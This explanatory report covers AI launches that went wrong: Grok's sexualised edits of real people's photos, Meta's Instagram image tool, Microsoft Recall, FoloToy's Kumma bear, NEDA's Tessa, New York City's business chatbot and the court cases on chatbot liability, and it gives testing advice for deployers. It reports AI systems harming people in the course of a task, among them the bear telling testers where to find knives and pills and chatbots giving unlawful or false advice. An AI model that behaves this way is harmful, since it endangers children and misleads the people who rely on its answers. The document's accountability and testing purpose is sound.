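A reviewer could have tested for the main danger in an afternoon by getting permission from five adult colleagues to use their photos, then asking Grok to put each of them in a bikini. If Grok complied 90% of the time, as the employee estimated, the chance that it would refuse all five requests was one in 100,000. That estimate is one person's impression, but even if Grok complied only half the time, the test would have had a 97% chance of exposing the problem.

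For legal reasons, photos of children need a different test. Reviewers could have given Grok ordinary photos of children, with their parents' permission, and asked for a harmless edit, such as changing a blue jumper to red, to see whether any part of the system detected that the person was a child. They could also have tested X's filter by adding a harmless picture to a copy of its database, editing the picture with Grok, and checking whether the filter still detected it.

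A reviewer in November could have expected thousands of abusive requests, but probably not a craze that multiplied Grok's output 14-fold in days, or one that the company's owner appeared to encourage. A limit on how many edited photos of real people Grok could post in a day would have contained the craze whatever its cause, even if no reviewer had predicted it.

### What X changed, and its defence

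On 8 January, X limited Grok's image creation on its platform to paying users. The number of pictures fell sharply, but subscribers could still make them. Clara Chappaz, France's ambassador for digital affairs and AI, called the change a "scam", according to Indonesia Tribune's *It's a Scam* (2026). By then, Malaysia and Indonesia had suspended access to Grok.

On 14 January, X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit images to show real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis. This time the rule also covered subscribers. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. A rule based on types of clothing is easy to get round, so a better one would cover any edit that sexualises a real person or exposes more of their body.

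The January restrictions on X did not extend to Grok's own app and website, where people could still make sexual pictures in private. X said that xAI would also block such images in the app in places where they were illegal, but the *Washington Post* found that users in the United States could still make them. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that in June *Wired* found dozens of sexual deepfakes (realistic fake images) of celebrities and a US politician on Grok's website. Nobody outside the company can count what people make in private, so the abuse may have fallen by much less than the number of public images did.

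Removing the existing pictures was also slow. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the Center's sample were still accessible, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

Musk said he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok". This does not contradict the Center's estimate, which includes children in swimwear and underwear. He added that Grok refuses to produce anything illegal, and that the company immediately fixes any bug that "adversarial hacking" exposes. But asking for a bikini in plain English is not hacking, so that explanation does not cover images made from such requests.

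X also said that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. In July 2026, xAI sued a user it accused of bypassing Grok's safeguards to make illegal images (Clubic, *Un utilisateur génère des contenus illégaux avec Grok, xAI l'attaque en justice*, 2026). Users who make such images are responsible for them, but that does not excuse a company that had seen the requests for months, built a tool that fulfilled them and published the results from its own account.

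### The investigations

The European Commission opened its case on 26 January 2026, partly to find out whether X had assessed Grok's risks before deploying it. X had used Grok in various ways since 2024, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026), but Vergnolle found that X's three annual risk reports left it out. Vergnolle also found that Grok comes in three variants, which gives X some room to argue about what counts as part of its own service. That argument is weakest for the variant that caused the scandal, because it posted on X from an X account.

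The case was still undecided in early December 2026. The Commission can order temporary measures, accept binding promises from X or find that it broke the law. While the case is open, national regulators cannot enforce the Digital Services Act over the same suspected breaches, according to PPC Land's *Europe confronts X over Grok risks*. Any delay by the Commission therefore delays enforcement of the Act. In July, the Commission approved X's plan to correct earlier violations of the Act (MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026)).

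In the UK, Ofcom opened an investigation into X on 12 January, partly to examine whether X updated its risk assessment before making significant changes (SCL, *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery*, 2026). In February, Ofcom decided that xAI was outside its jurisdiction and announced that it would test X and Grok using its own accounts (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). The Online Safety Act has a gap for some private chatbots, but the gap does not cover Grok's public replies on X. Katten's *Ofcom's Investigations into AI Platforms* explains that the Act treats an AI picture shared on a social network like any other post.

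In October, Ofcom narrowed the case to focus on illegal content and dropped its examination of X's duties to children for now. It had found that some accounts that hadn't completed an age check could see pornography on X, but this was unrelated to the reports about Grok, and X fixed it. *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) gives no findings on the remaining questions, but Ofcom promises another update before the end of the year.

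Canada's privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, finished sooner. He opened his investigation in January and concluded in June that the deepfakes had violated Canadian privacy law (BNN Bloomberg, *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law*, 2026). He had asked whether the companies obtained "valid consent" to use people's personal information for deepfakes (Karadeglija, *Privacy commissioner to release results of Grok deepfake investigation*, 2026). The investigation may have been quicker partly because this question is simpler than whether a company managed a "systemic risk" properly.

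Other cases could reveal more about what happened inside the companies. French police searched X's Paris office in February as part of a wider criminal investigation (Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026)). On 23 November, Virginia and Oregon sued X and SpaceX, which had bought xAI in February. They allege that Grok's makers deliberately set weak safeguards to attract users to a product that lagged behind its rivals. Le Fil IA's *Des États américains poursuivent SpaceX en justice* (2026), summarising a story in *Wired*, says the complaints quote safety instructions telling Grok to presume good faith and not to assume that "teenage" or "girl" means a minor. If those instructions are genuine and were in force at the time, somebody considered the risk before the scandal and chose a permissive rule. No court has ruled on the allegations.

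### Meta's Instagram tool

In July 2026, six months after the flood of pictures on X, Meta released an image model called Muse Image, along with a feature that let people mention a public Instagram account and get AI images based on that account's photos. Meta said the feature relied on existing privacy controls and that users could manage whether it used their public content. Screenshots spread quickly, and people asked when they had agreed to this. *Meta removes controversial Instagram AI feature after user backlash* (Lacsina) reports that Meta withdrew the feature in less than a week. The company admitted that it had "missed the mark" (Miller, 2026, *Meta shuts down AI tool after backlash over public Instagram accounts*) and did not say whether the feature would return.

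The Meta case is the less serious of the two. The complaints about Meta's tool concerned consent, and neither Lacsina nor Miller reports that it undressed anyone. Some users also feared that Meta would train models on their photos, but this was not established.

Meta has not published its review of the feature, but one should exist because the company's settlement with the FTC requires a written privacy review of every new product. The reviewer should have started with what people understood "public" to mean when they chose that setting. People with public accounts have agreed to let strangers look at their photos, but not obviously to let a stranger type their name and receive new pictures of them in places they have never been.

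The photos also often show people other than the account holder. A mother's public account may show her children, their friends and a grandmother who has never used Instagram. Even if the setting were clear, the mother would be deciding for all of them. Friends who noticed could ask her to change it, but they couldn't change it themselves.

Anyone who never finds the setting keeps the default. Suppose one account holder in twenty opens the setting. If the feature includes public accounts until their owners object, at least 95% will be in it, whatever they would have preferred, compared with at most 5%, all by choice, if owners must agree first. Meta appears to have included accounts by default. Privacy advocates rightly said that whether most people understood the controls mattered more than whether the controls existed.

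A test would have needed no technical skill. Meta could have invited thirty people with public accounts, shown each a picture the tool had made at a stranger's request, and asked whether they had expected this and how they would stop it. If most had been surprised, Meta could still have launched a version that worked only with the user's own photos, or one that asked the other person first. Either version would have kept much of the appeal, since the purpose was to make images feel more personal.

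The events on X and Canada's finding about consent, which had appeared less than a month earlier, were recent public warnings. It would have been harder to predict how many people would use the tool to humiliate somebody, or how well its filters would stop them. Meta withdrew the tool too soon for outsiders to find out.

Withdrawing a bad feature within days is much better than defending it at length, and Meta was not the only company to withdraw one that summer. *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later* (Stan, 2026) reports that an AI feature in Google Earth lasted a day. But a company that relies on public anger to find its mistakes will find only those that people can see and easily explain to one another. People could understand the Instagram tool from a screenshot, but no screenshot would have shown that a feature gave slightly worse advice to people in debt.

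### Microsoft Recall

Microsoft announced Recall in May 2024 as a main attraction of the Copilot+ PC, a new type of Windows computer. Recall would save a picture of the screen every few seconds and use AI to make the pictures searchable, so that a user could find a half-remembered recipe or email. Microsoft planned to release it with the first of these computers on 18 June, switched on by default, without first trying it in Windows Insider, its public testing programme.

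The company stressed that the pictures would stay on the user's computer and that the disk was encrypted. Disk encryption protects a laptop stolen while it is off. It does much less once the owner has signed in, because the computer then unlocks the files for the programs the owner runs, including malicious ones.

Outside researchers got early versions of Recall running before the release date. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher and former Microsoft employee, found that it kept the text from the screen in an ordinary, readable database. Alexander Hagenah published a free program, TotalRecall, that copied the data out and searched it. Criminals already used software that steals saved passwords from infected computers. With Recall, the same software could have taken months of messages, bank pages and medical letters. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office asked Microsoft what safeguards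 it had in place.

A simple test would have exposed this fault too. A reviewer could have shown a made-up password on the screen, then looked for it with a second program running under the same account. Microsoft has highly skilled security engineers, and only weeks earlier it had told staff to put security above new features. It has not publicly explained why the design got as far as it did.

On 7 June, Microsoft announced that Recall would be off unless the user turned it on, and that it would decrypt the data only after the user confirmed their identity with a face, a fingerprint or a PIN. Six days later, it removed Recall from the coming release. In September, Microsoft described a new design that stored the encryption keys and processed the data in a protected part of the system, let users uninstall Recall, and included a filter meant to leave out passwords and card numbers. It also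 said that its own security team had spent months attacking the design and that an outside firm had tested it. Windows Insider members received a preview in November 2024, and some of them found that the filter still missed card numbers in some situations.

Recall reached general release on Copilot+ PCs in April 2025, ten months late, and stays off until the user turns it on. In January 2026, Windows Central reported that Microsoft was reconsidering the feature because people inside the company thought its current form had failed. That April, Hagenah released a new version of his program. He considered the protected store sound, but showed that other software could intercept the data once the user had signed in to Recall. Microsoft replied that this did not cross a security boundary and was not a vulnerability.

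The redesign mainly protects the person who owns the computer. If a woman sends a friend a private photo or a disappearing message, Recall on the friend's computer may save a picture of it, and she has no way of knowing. The messaging app Signal responded in May 2025 by blocking screenshots of its window on Windows. Reviewers in 2024 could have foreseen this problem just by asking whose information appears on a screen. The particular route that Hagenah found two years later would have been much harder to predict, because it was in a design that did not yet exist.

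### What the cases share

All three features used material from people who had not chosen to take part: a woman in a photo on X, the friends on someone's Instagram account, and the sender of a message on someone else's screen. These people either had no control over the feature or could control it only through a setting they were unlikely to know about.

None of the three faults was rare, so five photographs, thirty interviews or one made-up password would have been enough to find them. The companies therefore cannot blame these failures on the difficulty of testing AI. Faults that anyone can reproduce make good news stories, so they are over-represented in the public record, and most bad launches may be harder to catch.

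In Grok's case, more testing might not have changed the outcome. If the former employees are right, people at X and xAI already knew what the tools could do and had said so, but lacked the power to stop the launch. There is no comparable public evidence about objections inside Meta or Microsoft, so those companies are as likely to have never asked about the risks as to have ignored the answers.

Outsiders then did the work that a review should have done, and how much this helped depended on when they did it. Microsoft had announced Recall four weeks before its planned release, and researchers found the fault in that time, when hardly anyone had the feature. Owners of public Instagram accounts learned about Meta's tool only once strangers could already use it. The first outsiders to test X's feature were the people using it to make pictures.

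## Chatbots launched by organisations that bought the technology

xAI, Meta and Microsoft made their own features, so they could at least examine every part of them. A charity, a clinic or a city office that wants a chatbot usually buys the technology. It then becomes a deployer, an organisation that offers the public a system built on someone else's model or product.

An organisation that buys a chatbot knows the people it serves, but it usually can't see how the supplier trained the model, what the supplier tested or when the supplier last changed something. The supplier, in turn, may know nothing about those people. A charity for people with eating disorders, for example, knows that advice to count calories can make them worse. For most adults, a limit of 2,000 calories a day is unremarkable advice, so a general safety test would be unlikely to flag it.

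The organisation that deploys a chatbot and the company that supplies it may each assume that the other has checked it for safety. The deployer trusts a large technology company not to sell something unsafe, and the supplier relies on terms of use that make the deployer responsible. The problem gets worse when more companies are involved. For example, a clinic may hire a contractor that rents a model from a third company. If each of them tests only its own part, nobody tests the answers that patients read.

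AI suppliers don't always ask who will use their customers' products. In 2026 the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, tried signing up as a developer with five AI companies. According to Futurism, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked "no substantive vetting questions" and requested little beyond contact and payment details. Only Anthropic asked what the testers wanted its models for.

### FoloToy's talking bear

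The group had become interested in sign-ups because of Kumma, a $99 AI teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy. *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025), published in November 2025, describes the group's tests of Kumma and other AI toys. Kumma ran by default on OpenAI's GPT-4o. OpenAI does not allow children under 13 to use its models, but it lets toy makers build on them. When the researchers asked about this, OpenAI referred them to its usage policies, which require developers to "keep minors safe". OpenAI also gives developers tools to detect harmful content, but the researchers could not tell whether toy makers had to use them.

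The researchers asked each toy about dangerous objects and adult subjects, first in brief exchanges and then in conversations of ten minutes to an hour. Kumma told them where to find knives, pills and matches, sometimes while advising them to ask an adult. When they switched it to a model from Mistral, it explained step by step how to strike a match. When a researcher mentioned sexual "kink" in the long conversations, which used GPT-4o, Kumma described several kinds in detail and added explicit ideas that nobody had raised.

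The testers were adults who pursued the subject, and they accepted that a child was unlikely to ask the same questions, so the test doesn't show how often a child would hear such answers. But a four-year-old could easily ask where the knives are. OpenAI had also acknowledged in August that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations, which gave FoloToy warning of that problem.

Two other toys did much better. Curio's stuffed rocket refused most of the questions about dangerous objects and kept to its limits in long conversations. Curio lists OpenAI among the firms that may receive a child's data. A robot called Miko 3 remembered almost nothing from one question to the next, so a conversation had little chance to escalate. The researchers did not know exactly which models these toys used, so differences between models may explain some of the results. Still, the comparison suggests that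 a toy maker can do a lot to make a general model safer for children.

OpenAI suspended FoloToy a day after the findings came out. FoloToy's chief executive, Larry Wang, said the company had withdrawn all its AI toys and was conducting an internal safety audit, according to CP24's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended* (2025). FoloToy put the toys back on sale before the end of November, after what it called a "full week of rigorous review". Landymore's *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* reports that customers could now choose between two versions of GPT-5.1. Neither company answered Landymore's questions about the restored access.

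FoloToy's *Building AI Toys for Families* describes the pause in sales as a choice rather than a regulatory requirement. That may be true, but the company had also just lost access to the model its bear used by default.

PIRG tested Kumma again in December and found that it no longer explained matches or kinks, according to an Ars Technica article, *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. This is a real improvement that outsiders confirmed. But FoloToy knew which subjects had caused trouble, so the result is weaker evidence about subjects PIRG had not tried. A week was also too short to learn how the new version behaves after months with the same child. Customers can choose the model, so FoloToy has several products to test. It says its new safeguards apply to every model and that users can't change them, which is a sensible design if the company has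 tested it with each one.

Other toy makers made the same mistake. PIRG tested seven chatbot toys in 2026, and two of them, a panda from GoLabs and a rabbit from Alilo, gave sexually explicit answers and said where to find dangerous items. The $120 panda listed ten places to look for knives (Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026)). As with Kumma, the filters became less reliable as conversations went on. OpenAI had said in December 2025 that it had no direct relationship with Alilo. When a toy maker gets its model through another company, the model's developer may not know that the toy maker is using it, and so may not know to suspend its access.

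### The upgrade to Tessa

FoloToy knew that its bear could produce new replies, but the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity, says it did not know that its chatbot, Tessa, could do so. Researchers had built Tessa with NEDA's funding, and the version they studied could give only replies that people had written in advance. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist who helped lead the work, said they chose this design because AI wasn't ready for people with eating disorders.

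The company Cass ran Tessa for NEDA free of charge. In 2022, as part of a "systems upgrade", Cass added a feature that let the chatbot write new answers. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reports that Cass's founder, Michiel Rauws, said NEDA's contract covered the change, but NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said Cass never told NEDA about it and that NEDA would not have approved it.

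In May 2023, Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had had an eating disorder herself, asked Tessa how it supported people with these disorders. It soon advised her to lose one to two pounds a week and to eat 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day than she burned. She published her concerns and sent screenshots to the charity, which took Tessa down "until further notice" within 24 hours, on 30 May.

In October 2022, the head of another eating disorders charity had already sent NEDA screenshots in which Tessa told her to replace "unhealthy" snacks with fruit. Rauws said this text came from the original script, but Fitzsimmons-Craft denied that her team had written it. Rauws also said that the new feature gave another unsuitable answer in early 2023 and that NEDA reported it to Cass. Thompson said she did not know which incident he meant. The charity and its supplier could not agree on who had written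 the chatbot's words, so neither could say which version the original research had tested.

NEDA was also closing its telephone helpline after more than 20 years, and in March Thompson had told volunteers that the charity would move towards using Tessa. She later said that the two decisions were separate and that the charity had not meant to suggest Tessa could replace human contact. Once Tessa was gone too, the tens of thousands of people who contacted the helpline each year had neither service.

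### New York City's business chatbot

New York City's chatbot gave wrong information about the law from early on, and the errors were not caused by an upgrade. The city launched it in autumn 2023, using Microsoft's AI service, to help business owners understand local rules. In its announcement, the city promised "trusted information from more than 2,000 NYC Business web pages", according to THE CITY's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024).

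Early in 2024, journalists at The Markup and THE CITY asked the chatbot ordinary questions. It said that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips, that shops could refuse cash and that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers, all of which were illegal. It also could not give the correct minimum wage. The people most likely to lose money were waiters and tenants who had never used the chatbot. A restaurant owner who was told he could take a cut of the tips might well have given the answer a thumbs-up.

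New York City's mayor, Eric Adams, kept the chatbot running and said it needed real-world experience to improve (The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024)). The city corrected some answers and added a warning not to treat them as legal or professional advice. The warning, though accurate, removed most of the reason for having the chatbot, because a business owner who has to look up every rule anyway saves no time by asking it first.

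In March 2025, the city extended the chatbot from business rules to general city services. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) found that the chatbot still gave different answers to identical questions. It first said it had no information about business waste, then answered in detail when the auditors repeated the question. It could not help with "any summer camp park program for kid 5 year old", which a business owner still learning English could easily write, but it answered once the auditors put the words in the usual order.

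The technology office said that the chatbot was more than 95% accurate. The auditors replied that the office had left out some questions, and that including them would have given 84.8% to 92.7% for August 2025. Of 70 people who rated an answer in July and August, 50 were dissatisfied. The auditors reported this as 71%, while the office divided the negative ratings by all the chatbot's answers and got about 2%. Neither figure is a good measure of accuracy, since about 97% of the more than 2,200 questions received no rating. None of these percentages measures how many answers would have led someone to break the law.

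The auditors recommended red-teaming, and the office replied that it already did this. But its evidence of testing before launch was a one-page summary from 2023, which did not show whether anyone had looked for wrong or inconsistent answers.

In January 2026, during a search for budget savings, the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and proposed closing it to save about half a million dollars. By 4 February the city had taken it offline and posted a notice that the "beta test has ended" (The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026)). The city had kept it online for about 22 months after the press reported the unlawful advice.

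### Who answers for a chatbot's words

The best-known ruling concerns a small refund that Air Canada refused to pay. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and he asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. The answer linked to the airline's page on the subject, which said that Air Canada did not give such refunds after travel.

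In February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including interest and fees, in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. The airline had in effect argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which the tribunal called "a remarkable submission". The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that a customer had no reason to check one part of the airline's website against another. Air Canada gave no information about how the chatbot worked, so the ruling doesn't show whether a supplier was at fault. Journalists who looked for the chatbot in the week of the ruling could not find it.

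A German court went further in May 2026. Aesthetify, a company offering cosmetic treatments, had a chatbot on its website that answered questions and booked appointments. Someone asked whether its two managing directors, doctors known publicly as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick, were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The chatbot said yes, although neither man had completed any specialist training. Asked again in different words, it gave them two more specialist titles, neither of which exists in Germany. It offered an appointment after each answer.

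The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sued, and the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled against Aesthetify on every point. The company argued that it did not control individual answers, and that a contractor had built the chatbot and trained it only on accurate text from the website. That text described some of the company's other doctors as specialists, so the chatbot may have attached their title to the wrong people. The court treated the chatbot as a technical tool, not a third party, and its answers as the company's own conduct. It also held the company responsible for its contractor.

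The court reasoned that people choosing a cosmetic doctor obviously want to know about qualifications, so Aesthetify should have expected the question and made sure before launch that the chatbot answered it correctly. After receiving a warning letter, the company had immediately switched the chatbot off and added an instruction and a word filter that stopped the false claims. The court took this as proof that it could easily have done the same earlier. However, a filter for one word would not stop the chatbot from making other false claims, such as that a doctor has twenty years of experience.

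Aesthetify also argued that people know chatbots make mistakes. The court replied that many people trust a machine's answer more than a person's, and that the company would hardly have installed a chatbot if it expected customers to distrust it.

The German ruling is not final, because the court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice (CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026)). But the broadcaster DW reported that another German court similarly treated Google's AI summaries, which had falsely linked companies to fraud, as Google's own content. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) takes the Canadian and Hamm decisions as early signs that judges will treat a chatbot's statements like any other text on a company's website.

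That reading is fair, but it rests on only three rulings, and the Canadian one does not bind other courts. The Hamm court did not decide whether a company is responsible for false statements that a user provokes with leading questions. None of the rulings settles how a deployer and its supplier should share the cost, which depends on their contract. For now, an organisation should assume that it will be responsible to the public for whatever its chatbot says, and try to recover its losses from the supplier if the contract allows it.

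### A review for a small organisation

A charity with ten employees can't run a trial or replay a million conversations. In about a week, though, it can question the supplier, test the chatbot with real enquiries, arrange to hear about changes, and name someone who can switch it off.

The questions for the supplier should be specific enough that a vague answer stands out.

| Question | Answer that should worry the buyer | Case |
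|---|---|---|
| Does it choose from fixed replies, or can it write new ones? | "It uses both," with no list of which replies are fixed | Tessa |
| Whose model does it use, and whom does that company exclude? | The model's maker bars the people the product is for | Kumma |
| May we see the test questions and the answers? | A one-page summary | New York City |
| What does it do when our documents don't contain the answer? | "It always finds an answer" | Aesthetify |
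| What can you change without our agreement? | "Upgrades are included" | Tessa |

These questions would have helped NEDA most, if it had asked them again after the upgrade. They would have done little for New York City, since Microsoft had no reason to know the local law on tips. Some suppliers won't answer, but the buyer can then decide not to buy. In January 2026, more than 100 organisations and experts complained that toy makers do not disclose which models they use or how they test their products, according to Fairplay's *100 experts and organizations urge transparency from AI toy companies* (2026).

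The most valuable test uses the organisation's own enquiries. The people who answer its phones and emails can pick the 50 hardest from the past year, keep the original spelling, and write down the correct answers before seeing the chatbot's. They should ask each question three times, because the chatbot's answers vary. At two minutes per answer, the 150 answers take five hours. The test would very probably have caught the false claims about tips and specialist titles, and might have caught Air Canada's mistake, since bereaved customers probably often ask about refunds.

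Even if the chatbot answers all fifty questions correctly, its true error rate could be as high as 6%. On subjects where one wrong answer could do serious damage, it should therefore show the official page or pass the person to a member of staff. Old enquiries would also have helped FoloToy little, because nobody had yet talked to its bear. Someone at the company needed to talk to it for an hour as a curious child might, and then as a child trying to shock it.

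The contract should require written notice before any change to the model, its instructions or the way it produces answers, and let the organisation refuse the change or end the contract. NEDA might still have had the same dispute, because Cass believed that its contract already covered the upgrade. A deployer therefore needs its own check, such as asking the same 20 questions every Monday. If a change spoils 5% of answers, there is about a 64% chance that at least one of the 20 answers will be spoiled. A scripted chatbot is much easier to check, because every reply should match the script word for word. A single new sentence from Tessa would have revealed the upgrade months before Maxwell did. These checks detect only changes, so they would not help with a chatbot that was wrong from the first day, such as New York's.

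Finally, one named person needs the authority and technical means to switch the chatbot off, with a deputy for when that person is away. Maxwell's conversation took place over a holiday weekend, and NEDA still acted within a day. New York City could have switched its chatbot off just as quickly, but the mayor had publicly defended it, so an employee with access to the switch would probably not have dared to use it. A rule agreed before launch, such as taking the chatbot offline the same day an answer telling someone to break the law is confirmed, would have given that employee some protection.

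A company that sells a chatbot inside a physical product needs a way to update or silence it remotely, because stopping sales does not affect the units already sold. FoloToy could withdraw its Kumma bear from its shop, but the bears it had already sold were in children's bedrooms. A charity can switch off its chatbot, but people may urgently need the service. It should therefore keep its helpline open until the chatbot has worked well for many months, and afterwards keep enough trained staff to take the calls if the chatbot fails.
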